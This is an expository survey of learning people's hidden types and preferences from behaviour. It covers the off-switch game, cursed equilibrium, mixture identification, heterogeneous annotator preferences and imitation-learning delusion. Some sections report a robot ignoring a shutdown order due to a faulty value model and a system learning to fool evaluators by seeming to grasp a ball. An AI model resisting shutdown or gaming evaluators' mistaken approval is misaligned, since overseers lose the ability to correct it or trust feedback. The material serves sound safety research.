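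Changing what information people have has similar effects. If someone covers the shelves, a person who points at what they want has to guess where it is, while a person following a ritual can carry on as before. Records from before the shelves were covered fit both people equally well, so an assistant can't use them to predict that the two will now behave differently.

### The off-switch game

The same reasoning applies when a machine has to decide whether to let a person overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U but the robot does not, so U is the person's type. The robot has three options:

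- It can act at once, which earns U.
- It can switch itself off, which earns 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either permits it, which earns U, or switches the robot off, which earns 0.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. Suppose that U is +2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and that the person permits 60% of proposals. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, or 0.8. If the person permits exactly the good actions, waiting for permission has an expected value of 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. If permission is independent of U, waiting has 60% of the expected value of acting, or 0.48.

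Between and beyond these cases lie many others. In every row of this table, the person permits 60% of proposals overall:

| Share of good actions permitted | Share of bad actions permitted | Average reward from waiting | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.2 | Wait |
| 90% | 15% | 1.02 | Wait |
| 60% | 60% | 0.48 | Act |
| 33⅓% | 100% | 0 | Act |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that five numbers determine the robot's best choice. Three describe the action: the chance that it is good, its average value if it is good and its average value if it is bad. The other two are the chances that the person decides correctly in each case. Records of how often the person permits actions give the robot only one equation for those last two numbers. When the person permits 60% of actions overall, waiting is better than acting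 only if they permit more than about 78% of good actions, and therefore fewer than a third of bad ones.

Wängberg and colleagues also apply Harsanyi's device to the person's mistakes. They replace a person who sometimes chooses badly with a perfectly rational one whose preferences are sometimes reversed, and let nature draw which kind of person the robot meets. How well the person decides becomes a second hidden type, alongside U.

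Another way to see what the records lack is to write the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, as

gain = Cov(permission, U) − |E[U]| · P(correction).

Here E[U] is the robot's average estimate of U, and a correction occurs whenever the person overrides what the robot would otherwise have done. The covariance measures how strongly permission rises with value. In the example, the second term is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, and the covariance is 0.72 if permission tracks value perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated. The gain is therefore 0.4 in the first case and −0.32 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive this formula for normally distributed U. Records of past permissions show how often the person makes corrections, but not the covariance.

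### Does uncertainty make an AI defer?

The off-switch game underlies a hopeful argument about AI safety. An AI that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because a person reaching for the switch gives it useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a perfectly rational person never does better by bypassing them, and does strictly worse if it thinks that U, the value of its action to the person, could be positive or negative.

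The argument also assumes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state, that people are reasonably good at choosing what they prefer. They note that if the person's decision is random and independent of U, waiting never beats the better of acting and switching off. Their example of someone who chooses badly is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not give the child an off switch.

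Greater uncertainty about human goals doesn't make deferring worthwhile if the person's permission is unrelated to those goals. Suppose the possible values in the example are +11 and −14.5, with the same probabilities. The average is still 0.8, and waiting for unrelated permission still earns 0.48, but waiting now earns 6.6 if permission tracks value. A robot unsure whether permission tracks value should wait in the original game if it thinks the chance is above 4/9, whereas in the new game a chance of about 5% is enough. Uncertainty about human goals therefore strengthens the case for deferring, as long as the robot thinks people's decisions might reflect those goals. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result, that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to defer to an imperfectly rational person.

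This credence can't come from records of permission alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls the premise that human interventions are informative "an engineering commitment", because nobody can infer both a person's goals and their rationality from behaviour without further assumptions. In a related argument, the philosopher Sven Neth claims in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that an AI might not value learning, and that even one that does might not learn our actual preferences.

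A reader replied to Freedman and Gleave's essay that people don't have to be rational, provided that the robot knows how they go wrong. The shelf example supports this. If people who want the right item always point left, and a third of those who want the left item do too, copying the pointing earns only 0.2. An assistant that knows this can fetch the opposite item and earn 0.8. In the reader's view, the danger is a wrong model of how people's values lead to their actions. One of the two essayists agreed that this problem is severe, thought it impossible to eliminate, and preferred to look for systems that still work when the human model is wrong.

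A designer could instead build the robot to assume that people are rational, so that it defers whether or not they are. In the example, this loses 0.32 per decision if permission is meaningless, which might be acceptable for keeping control of a machine that may have other faults. However, as Freedman and Gleave note, the robot would also treat a mistaken approval as proof that a harmful plan was good.

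Some of those other faults would make a robot ignore its off switch anyway. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, and ignores an order to shut down. It loses 50 in one game out of twenty, which averages 2.5 per game, while the person can never gain more than 2. Hard-coding the robot to obey the order raises the average payoff to 0.9, unless the robot can avoid situations in which a person could give the order. Carey concludes that a shutdown guarantee should depend on something like one small, verified component rather than on the robot's whole model of human values.

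The robot's model of the person can also determine whether the person can correct the robot at all. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Adding a block at the side is the only good next step towards the first shape, while the side and the top are equally good steps towards the second. The robot assumes that the person picks among good steps at random, as if working alone, so a block at the side only doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot starts more than two thirds confident in the second shape, it will finish the second shape whatever the person does. A robot that expects people to choose informative moves would take the side block as a request for the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have made that clear by using the top.

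A perfectly rational person may still judge an AI's proposed action poorly if the AI knows something they don't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI that has written code to delete files. The code is written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. The AI knows which version the code is for, but only the person knows which version the computer runs. Running code that matches gives a reward of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old version, for a reward of −5, while old code on the new version gives −1. If all four combinations are equally likely and the AI always asks, the person should permit the code only on the new version, and the average reward is 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues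 also prove that always deferring is optimal if the AI has no relevant information that the person lacks.

### Cursed equilibrium

People also make the mistake of treating informative behaviour as if it meant nothing. Eyster and Rabin model this mistake with what they call a cursed equilibrium, in which each player correctly predicts how often other people take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on their types. A number χ (chi) between 0 and 1 measures the neglect. In the symbols used above, a player with cursedness χ replaces another person's policy π(a | h, θ) with

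χ · m(a | h) + (1 − χ) · π(a | h, θ).

When χ is 0, the player makes no mistake. When χ is 1, they use the marginal policy for every type, as if actions carried no information about types.

Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a used car priced at $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The seller knows which it is and will sell only if it's a lemon, so the buyer should refuse. A fully cursed buyer knows that the seller agrees half the time but ignores why, so they value the car at $1,500 and buy it. A buyer cursed to degree χ values it at $1,500 × χ and buys if χ is above 2/3.

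A cursed assistant would make the same kind of mistake at the shelves. When the person points right, it would give the right-hand item a probability of 1 − 0.6χ, and it would ignore the pointing if χ were above 5/6. In the off-switch example, a cursed robot would act without asking if χ were above 5/9. An uncursed assistant would make the same choices if it believed that the person acted on their type with probability 1 − χ. The neglect is harmless when all types act alike, because the person's actions then don't depend on their type.

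Eyster and Rabin suggest how people could become fully cursed even with plenty of data. New bidders might study the bids in many past auctions without learning what earlier bidders knew or what the items sold turned out to be worth. If they don't think about why people bid as they did, they will learn only the distribution of bids. A system that learns only a marginal policy from behaviour data, and then uses it for every type, is in much the same position.

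The experimental evidence for cursedness is good, though the theory doesn't fit it perfectly. In one experiment, subjects offered to buy a firm worth 1.5 times as much to them as to its owner. The owner's value was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the owner knew it. An owner accepts any offer above that value, so a firm bought for b is worth only 0.75b to the buyer on average, and every positive offer loses money in expectation. Fully cursed buyers would offer 0.375. Most subjects offered between 0.5 and 0.75, so they made the predicted kind of mistake but overbid by more than the theory predicts.

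Cohen and Li (2026) question the equilibrium part of the theory in *Cursed Rationalizability*. Players experienced enough to know how often others take each action should also have noticed their own losses, and experience does tend to weaken the mistake. Cohen and Li therefore keep the faulty inference but drop the requirement that players predict others' behaviour correctly. They also cite an experiment in which subjects bid against computer players that copied the subjects' own earlier bids. The results count against the idea that cursed players literally believe others ignore their own private information.

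People may also neglect the link less when they have seen the other person act. Eyster and Rabin raised this possibility, and an earlier paper by Cohen and Li, *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), builds it into the theory. In their model, players draw conclusions from actions they observe but neglect what hypothetical actions would reveal. By this account, people would do better as the assistant at the shelves, who sees the pointing before fetching anything, than as the robot in the off-switch game, which must decide whether to wait when the person has not yet responded.

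## Assumptions that let types be recovered

The proof that behaviour alone can't reveal types allowed people's actions to depend on their history and type in any way. A learner that assumes some limit on this dependence can often recover much more, including how common each type is and how each type behaves. Economists and statisticians have studied many such assumptions. Any of them may be false, and the learner usually can't check them with the data it learns from.

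### One choice per person

Suppose the learner sees a single choice from each of many people. It somehow knows that people who want the left item point left 90% of the time and that people who want the right item do so 15% of the time. If 60% of all people point left, the share s who want the left item must satisfy

0.9s + 0.15(1 − s) = 0.6,

so s is 0.6. Because the learner knew how each type behaves, it could work out how common each type is.

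Kops and colleagues write the general form of this equation as p = Mπ, where p lists the share of people who choose each option, M is a table with one column of choice probabilities for each type, and π (not a policy here) lists the share of people of each type. They study when only one π can satisfy the equation.

Suppose a canteen serves bean stew, cheese pie and chicken to three types of customer, who choose as follows:

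| Dish | Vegans | Vegetarians | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean stew | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Cheese pie | 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Chicken | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The canteen sells 50% stew, 30% pie and 20% chicken. Only the last type eats chicken, and they choose it half the time, so they must be 40% of customers. They account for 10 of the 30 percentage points of pie. Vegetarians account for the other 20, and since they choose pie two thirds of the time, they are 30% of customers. The remaining 30% are vegans.

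This works because each type can be paired with a dish of its own. Kops and colleagues call such a pairing a matching: every type gets a different option, and each gets one that it sometimes chooses. The canteen has only one matching, which pairs vegans with stew, vegetarians with pie and everyone else with chicken. Their theorem has three parts:

- If there is exactly one matching, the shares are identifiable whatever the positive numbers in M are.
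- If there is at least one matching, the shares are identifiable for almost all values of those numbers.
- If there is no matching, the shares are never identifiable.

For example, if some customers avoid both meat and milk because of allergies, they and the vegans will eat only stew. Those two types can't each have their own dish, and no amount of sales data will show how many customers belong to each type.

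To check for a matching, an analyst only needs to know which entries of M are zero. The proof treats the shares as identifiable when the columns of M are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. An analyst who knows the numbers in M then gets a unique answer, but knowing which entries are zero isn't enough to work out those numbers. If vegetarians always chose pie and the others always chose chicken, the zeros would still be correct, but the same sales would imply 50% vegans, 30% vegetarians and 20% others.

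The words "almost all" also matter for the shelves. If both types sometimes point each way, there are two matchings, and the shares are identifiable unless both types point left equally often. That exception is the type-independent policy, one of the two hypotheses the learner wants to compare, so the learner cannot ignore it, as statisticians often can when an exception covers a negligible fraction of the possible parameter values. The learner could rule it out by assuming that people who want the left item never point right, while people who want the right item sometimes do. That would leave only one matching, but the learner would have assumed from the start that pointing depends on the type.

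Kops and colleagues also consider shoppers who differ in how small a difference in quality they notice. Each shopper takes the most eye-catching of the items that they can't tell apart from the best. If the best item is always the most eye-catching, everyone takes it and the types look alike. If the shop sometimes displays its goods so that the worse an item is, the more eye-catching it is, each type takes a different item on those occasions. An analyst who knows how often the shop does this can work out the share of shoppers of each type.

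### Several choices by the same person

With repeated choices, a learner can recover the numbers in M as well as the shares, provided that it assumes people's choices don't influence one another. Suppose each person points left with a fixed personal probability, and their choices are otherwise independent. Then

P(left, left) − P(left)² = the variance of the personal probabilities.

About 36% of people would point left twice if everyone had the same 0.6 probability of pointing left. A higher share means that people differ, so two choices per person are enough to show that hidden types matter.

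de Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, make a similar point about people deciding whether to accept a treatment, such as a subsidised service. Repeated observations can separate people who choose at random from people whose choices are fixed in advance, if each person's probabilities are stable and their choices are independent given those probabilities. As de Paula and Tamer acknowledge, such a test can reject the theory that each person makes the same fixed choice every time, but not the theory that everyone follows a more complicated fixed plan.

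A learner that assumes a person's choices are independent given their type will mistake habits for types. In the urn model of habit formation, people point left twice 40% of the time. The learner would estimate that the probability of pointing left has a variance of 0.04 across people, although everyone started out the same.

Two choices reveal that people differ, but not what the types are. Consider two populations:

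| | Half point left with probability 0.9, half with probability 0.3 | 80% point left with probability 0.75, 20% never do |
|---|---|---|
| P(left) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| P(left, left) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| P(left, left, left) | 0.378 | 0.3375 |

The populations agree on every sequence of two choices, but a third choice separates them. If the learner assumes that there are exactly two types, it can also work backwards from these figures to the types themselves:

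1. Any two numbers are the solutions of some equation x² = cx + d, so the two personal probabilities are too.
2. Averaging that equation over the population gives 0.45 = 0.6c + d. Multiplying it by x before averaging gives 0.378 = 0.45c + 0.6d.
3. These two equations give c = 1.2 and d = −0.27, so x² = 1.2x − 0.27. The solutions are 0.9 and 0.3.
4. An average of 0.6 then requires equal shares.

The same steps with 0.3375 give the probabilities 0.75 and 0 from the other population.

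This calculation is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the learner measured 36% instead of 37.8%, it would infer that 66% of people point left 82% of the time and the rest 18% of the time. It would need three choices from each of roughly 560 people just to make the gap between the two populations in the table twice its standard error.

The calculation also depends on the number of types. A population of three types, in which 31% of people always point left, 9% always point right and 60% point left with probability 0.48, matches the first column of the table up to rounding. Five choices per person would be enough to distinguish it from the population of two types. In general, a learner needs 2r − 1 choices per person to recover r types of this simple kind. If the personal probabilities can have any distribution, T choices per person reveal only its first T moments, which are the averages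 of q, q² and so on up to q^T, where q is a person's probability of pointing left. De Paula and Tamer also find that short records identify only moments of this kind.

### Kruskal's condition

Two types can still be recoverable even if people behave differently on different occasions, for example because the items on the shelves have changed. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006) explain this in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, where they describe earlier work by Hall and Zhou. With two actions and three occasions, there are seven unknowns: the share of one type, and the probability that each type points left on each occasion. The data supply seven independent probabilities, which is just enough. With two occasions, the data supply only three probabilities for five unknowns.

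The mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved a more general condition in 1977. Take three occasions on which people's choices are independent given their type. For each occasion, write every type's action probabilities as a column, and let k be the largest number such that any k of the columns are linearly independent. With r types, the shares and all the action probabilities are identifiable if

k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

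Two types who behave differently on all three occasions meet this condition, since 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If they behave identically on one occasion, the total is 5, which is too low. Three types require a total of 8, but three choices between two shelves give at most 6, because k can't exceed the number of actions. A learner with five choices per person can treat the first two as one combined choice and the next two as another. For three types with different fixed probabilities, the total is then 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The formula 2r − 1 also gives five choices for three types.

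Kops and colleagues combine this condition with their matchings. On each occasion, they replace k with a number v such that any v of the types can be matched with different options. If the three values of v add up to at least 2r + 2, the shares and choice probabilities are identifiable for almost all parameter values. The analyst now needs to know only which entries of M are zero, because the other entries can be estimated from repeated choices. "Almost all" still excludes types that behave alike, but the data can now provide evidence against that case, because a person's choices would then be uncorrelated.

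Observing a person in varied situations can make up for a short record. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, show that three occasions can be enough to recover more than two types in a simple case where the person's type has no direct effect on which situations arise. There must be at least as many distinct situations as types, and the types must react differently enough to them. An assistant might therefore learn more by moving the shelves around than by watching the person with the same arrangement for longer.

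However, these methods recover types only up to relabelling. They can show that half of people point left with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, but not which half wants the left item. In the canteen, the analyst already knows what vegans avoid, so a type that eats only stew must be the vegans. At the shelves, labelling the types requires a further assumption, and the natural one is that people who point left more often are more likely to want the left item.

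### When people remember

The methods above will fail if people's choices influence their later choices. Economists usually respond by assuming a limit on how far back this influence reaches. Under a first-order Markov assumption, a choice can depend on the person's type and their previous choice, but on nothing earlier. Kasahara and Shimotsu argue that six occasions are then enough to recover the types if this dependence stays the same over time.

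Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, explain where the number six comes from. Among people of the same type who pointed left on the first, third and fifth occasions, the second, fourth and sixth choices are independent of one another, because any influence between them would have to pass through a choice that is the same for all of them. This leaves three independent choices, as in Kruskal's condition.

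Higgins and Jochmans also identify a gap in this argument. A learner has to repeat it for people who pointed right on the odd-numbered occasions, and each analysis puts the types in an arbitrary order, so the argument doesn't show which type in one analysis matches which type in the other. Suppose the learner finds that, after a left, one type points left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, while after a right, the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. If the type with 0.9 after a left has 0.1 after a right, it has a very strong habit and the other type has almost none. If it has 0.4 after a right, both types have habits of similar strength.

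Other economists have filled this gap by assuming that types can be ranked by their behaviour. Higgins and Jochmans instead use people who switch between left and right. Such a person has the same type before and after the switch, so their records show which probabilities belong together. This method needs only four occasions if each choice can depend on the previous one, or 3 + p if it can depend on the previous p choices. The types must behave differently enough, and each must sometimes move between the actions. With two actions, the method can handle at most two types with four occasions and four types with six.

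The limit on memory is essential because, without it, the marginal policy can reproduce any record without types. A learner with ten occasions per person can use this method if it assumes that people's choices depend on no more than the previous seven occasions, but it can't verify that assumption from the ten occasions alone.

The number of types is also hard to establish. Kasahara and Shimotsu say that their requirement of sufficiently varied behaviour "is not empirically testable from the observed data", while Higgins and Jochmans describe a similar requirement as directly testable. These claims differ less than they seem to, because Higgins and Jochmans assume the number of types is known. With two actions and four occasions, the table of probabilities they test can reveal at most two types, so a population with three could be mistaken for one with two. Bunting (2023), in *Continuous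 permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, notes that in general the data identify only a lower bound on the number of types.

Bunting avoids choosing the number of types by assuming more about how people decide: they maximise a utility function of a particular form, and random shocks with a known distribution affect their choices. If some observable condition varies continuously and affects people's payoffs, a short record can identify any distribution of types, including a continuous one. One application is to taxi drivers, who decide when to end their shifts and may differ in how much they value extra earnings. Because the model assumes that drivers pursue what they value, it yields their preferences as well as their behaviour. If drivers stop out of habit, its estimates of their preferences will be wrong.

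People's behaviour may also depend on temporary shocks, such as passing moods, as well as on their permanent types. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (Bruneel-Zupanc, 2025) allows for both in a model of people who decide whether to work and how much to spend. The method needs more than six observations per person to recover the permanent types. To deal with the temporary shocks, it assumes that whether someone worked last period affects their spending now only through whether they work now. That may be reasonable for the cost of changing jobs, but it is another assumption the analyst has to defend.

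Even a long record may lack the events needed to tell two models apart. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* gives the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The planner can never learn from the records whether delays last into the next period, because no shipment uses the route in that period. A single shipment just after a late delivery would test this.

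### When the order of choices matters

Suppose again that people start by pointing left with probability 0.6 and then repeat their latest choice with probability 0.9. The order of their choices rules out fixed personal probabilities, but it doesn't show that the cause is a habit. At least two other explanations give the same probability to every sequence of any length:

- **Serial correlation:** people point at whichever shelf is better lit. The lighting favours the left shelf at first with probability 0.6, and stays the same between occasions with probability 0.9. The records don't include the lighting.
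- **Changing types:** people always point at the item they want. They want the left item at first with probability 0.6, and keep the same wish between occasions with probability 0.9.

A learner using the panel methods above would assume that types are permanent and that earlier choices influence later ones, so it would conclude that people have a strong habit. An assistant that accepted this conclusion would ignore people's pointing, even though the pointing reveals exactly what they want if their types are actually changing.

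### Hidden types among annotators

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they learn from human preferences. They typically show an annotator two responses to the same prompt and record which one the annotator prefers. They then train a reward model to give each response a score r, so that the probability of preferring response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one score for all annotators, but they may differ in expertise, politics or how much detail they like. These differences are hidden types if the data don't record them.

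*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how fitting a single reward model to pairwise comparisons averages over annotators' private types. When all pairs of responses are equally common in the data, the model ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory of how often each response beats the others. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A wins 55% of its comparisons, B wins 72.5% and C wins 22.5%, so the model scores B highest even though most annotators prefer A to B. If the developers left C out of the data, A would come first.

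B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developers didn't choose this voting rule, and the comparisons don't show how strongly each group feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, so that developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign of possible disagreement.

Recovering the types themselves is harder. Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half ranked them C, A, B, or if everyone tossed a coin. B is everyone's second choice in the first population and A is in the second, but developers who see only one comparison per annotator can't tell which response is the compromise.

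Suppose that in one population, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in another, anyone who prefers A to B prefers C to B. Researchers can tell these populations apart if they know which comparisons came from the same annotator. Keeping annotators' identities, or at least a code for each annotator, can therefore make types recoverable without any new comparisons.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) argues that binary comparisons can't identify hidden preferences when each annotator supplies only limited data, however many annotators there are. Rankings of three or more responses can identify them, even if the rankings are incomplete, because each ranking links several comparisons by the same person.

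Kruskal's condition gives a more positive result for binary comparisons, but only under stronger assumptions. If there are exactly two types and they differ on each of three comparisons, three answers per annotator can identify the share of each type and how often it prefers each response. The answers must be independent given the type, so an annotator who is tired or tries to be consistent with an earlier answer would violate this assumption. If preferences vary continuously, three answers reveal much less.

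Developers who want one model for everybody may not need to identify every type. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues argue in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that the best single policy maximises the average reward across types. They find that developers can't learn even this average without more information about the annotators.

### What each type wants

Suppose every assumption so far holds, and the learner correctly finds that half of people point left with probability 0.9. It still doesn't know what those people want. The exponential model of noisy choice gives the probability of pointing left as

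1 / (1 + e^(−βv)),

where v is how much more the person values the left item than the right one, and β is how reliably their actions follow their values. A probability of 0.9 means that βv is about 2.2. The person may have a mild preference for the left item and act on it fairly reliably, with v = 2.2 and β = 1. They may have a strong preference but act on it unreliably, with v = 22 and β = 0.1. They may even want the right item and systematically point the wrong way, with v = −2.2 and β = −1. Perhaps they think that they are pointing at the shelf the assistant should leave alone.

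Armstrong and Mindermann generalised this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide an agent into a reward, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into a policy. Behaviour reveals only the policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so without assumptions about the planner, a person's behaviour is consistent with any reward.

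A natural reply is that some of these explanations are absurdly complicated, and that the learner should choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that several absurd explanations are among the simplest available:

- The person is perfectly rational, and what they want is to take exactly the actions that their policy prescribes.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational and wants the opposite.
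- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.

Each of these absurd explanations takes only slightly longer to describe than the policy itself. The true explanation probably takes longer, because it must also separate people's preferences from their biases. Favouring simplicity therefore gives no reason to expect a learner to find the true explanation, and may well lead it to an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which parts of behaviour express preferences and which are mistakes.

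Here, the learner may know exactly how each type acts, and even which type each person belongs to, and still give people the opposite of what they want. This differs from the problem in the equivalence proof, where the learner couldn't tell whether a type affected a person's actions.

People infer one another's preferences every day, so some assumptions evidently work well enough. We generally assume that others are trying to get what they want, and we take into account what they know. If someone asks for the box on the left because they think it holds tea, we infer that they want tea, even if somebody has swapped the boxes and that one now holds coffee.

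### Models of human belief

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, formalize this last kind of allowance. They consider a person who evaluates an AI system's behaviour but may misunderstand what it did. In one early experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that treats their approval as a judgement of what actually happened will learn to hold its hand there. Given what the evaluators believed, it can learn that they approve of grasping.

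In the model, people judge behaviour by its features. Each feature has a weight, which may be positive or negative, and a person's feedback is

the sum over features of (amount the person believes is present) × (weight).

The true value of the behaviour is the same sum with the actual amounts. A system that knows what the person believes can work out the weights from their feedback and use them to calculate the true value.

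Suppose an evaluator rates code, and one feature is whether the code has a security flaw. They give a score of 5 to valid code that contains a flaw they didn't notice. If they never notice a flaw in any of the code they see, we can't infer from their ratings how much weight they give to security flaws, and a reward that favours flaws would fit their feedback perfectly.

Now suppose the evaluator also rates a second piece of code, which is just as valid but has a flaw they notice, and gives it 1. The system can infer that a flaw has a weight of −4 and correct the value of the first piece from 5 to 1, even though the evaluator still hasn't noticed its flaw.

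Lang and Forré prove that feedback leaves no such ambiguity if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the person believes they have seen. People can therefore be wrong about many cases, as long as their beliefs vary enough across cases and those beliefs are known to the system. Prior knowledge about the features' weights can also help, for example that two features always have opposite weights.

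This answers only part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The belief model corrects for mistakes about the world, but the overall model still assumes that people give higher scores to behaviour they believe is better. If the evaluator had misread the scale and given high scores to bad code, the same calculation would give the flaw a weight of +4.

Learning the person's preferences also requires knowing their beliefs, which are just as hidden. Lang and Forré point out that one belief model always fits the feedback. This model has a single feature, goodness, but using it requires already knowing how good everything is.

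To make the requirement more realistic, they allow the system to use a broader belief model that can represent everything the true one can. The system will still infer the right values if the person's feedback leaves no ambiguity in the broader model. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain the features people think in, but they haven't tested this. A broader model is more likely to include the person's actual beliefs, but it never leaves less ambiguity than the true model and may leave more, so the system may need feedback on a wider range of cases.

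## Learning from recorded demonstrations

Developers often have to learn about people from a fixed set of records, such as videos of people working or logs of what they typed. They can use a model learned from these records to predict what a person will do next, as a robot must to keep out of someone's way, or to choose actions in the person's place, as when a self-driving car copies human drivers. Even a model that predicts people as well as possible can produce bad actions when used in their place, because the people acted on private types that the records don't include.

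### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning trains a model to reduce its average loss, usually the negative log of the probability it gave to the action the person took. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people took each action after each history. These frequencies are the marginal policy, so behaviour cloning learns exactly what is needed for prediction without explicit types, provided that the model's input includes the person's earlier actions.

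### Delusion in imitators

Suppose that everyone in the records always wanted the same one of two items and always pointed at it, and that 60% wanted the left item. A clone trained on these records now points on behalf of a new person, and a helper fetches whatever the clone points at. The clone has no information about this person, so it points left with probability 0.6. If it points left, it then assigns probability 1 to this person wanting the left item, because everyone in the records who pointed left wanted that item. It will point left from then on, although it first chose left by chance and there is still a 40% chance that the person wants the other item.

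*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "self-delusion" for a model treating its own actions as evidence of what the expert knew. In its simplest example, one box contains a prize and another a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that learns from drivers who have heard a forecast of ice. The car has no forecast, and might infer from its own high speed that the road is free of ice.

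The mistake lies in how the clone applies Bayes' rule. If a person takes action a and the learner then observes a response o, the learner should update its estimate of the type by

P(θ | h, a, o) ∝ P(θ | h) · π(a | h, θ) · P(o | h, a, θ).

The middle factor belongs there because the person chose a knowing θ. A system that chose a without knowing θ has to leave that factor out:

P(θ | h, do(a), o) ∝ P(θ | h) · P(o | h, a, θ).

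The notation do(a) comes from causal inference and means that something other than the person's policy set the action. The system can learn about the type from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them. So if a person and a system take turns, the record has to show which of them took each action.

Delusion also makes a system too confident to ask for help. A clone that gives the left item a probability of 1 will calculate that asking what the person wants has no value, even when the answer would be very useful.

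The marginal policy alone is not enough to correct the mistake, because two different explanations of people's behaviour give identical records. If people merely have a habit of repeating their first choice, a clone that repeats its own first choice is doing what they would do. If people repeat it because they have permanent types, the same behaviour in the clone is a delusion. The developer therefore needs to know something about the causes of the behaviour, as Ortega and colleagues point out.

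Delusion requires a real person whose type the clone can get wrong. If a game developer fills a virtual shop with invented customers, a clone that points left by chance and then keeps pointing left is behaving correctly, because 60% of customers always point left. By the equivalence proof, a clone that has learned the marginal policy produces every possible record of behaviour with the right probability.

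### Practising before taking over

A clone can recover from its delusion if people's reactions are informative enough, but weak reactions may not correct it. Suppose people point at the item they want 90% of the time, and the records also show their reactions to the item they receive. They smile 70% of the time when they get the item they want and 30% of the time when they get the other one, and otherwise frown. If a clone takes over, points left and gets a frown, the probability that the person wants the left item should fall from 60% to 39%. But the clone also counts its own pointing as evidence of what the person wants, so its estimate rises to 85%, and it will probably point left again.

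More frowns may not correct the clone's mistake. Once it is nearly certain that the person wants the left item, it copies people who want that item and points left 90% of the time. It then mistakes its own pointing for evidence of what the person wants, which on average adds as much false confidence as 90% reliable smiles and frowns would remove. The clone will therefore eventually recover if the smiles and frowns are more reliable than the pointing it learned from, but if they are less reliable, it can keep favouring the wrong shelf forever.

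In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) found similarly sharp changes in a version with five options. They varied how often the expert chose wrongly and how often the feedback was misleading, and a small change in either could switch cloning from success to failure. When cloning failed, the imitator picked an option at random and kept repeating it, so it was right only a fifth of the time even after 2,000 steps. An imitator that left its own actions out of Bayes' rule matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Both imitators calculated their probabilities from a known model, so poor training can't explain the difference.

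Engineers had seen this repetition before anyone explained it in these terms. Swamy and colleagues cite several projects in which imitators that had learned to drive kept repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration action.

One remedy is to let the imitator practise while the person watches and says what they would do at each step. This method, DAgger, adds the imitator's own histories to the training data. In the example with smiles, when the imitator points left and gets a frown in its first practice attempt, the person wants the left item only 39% of the time. The imitator therefore learns from the person's answers to point right more often than left after a frown.

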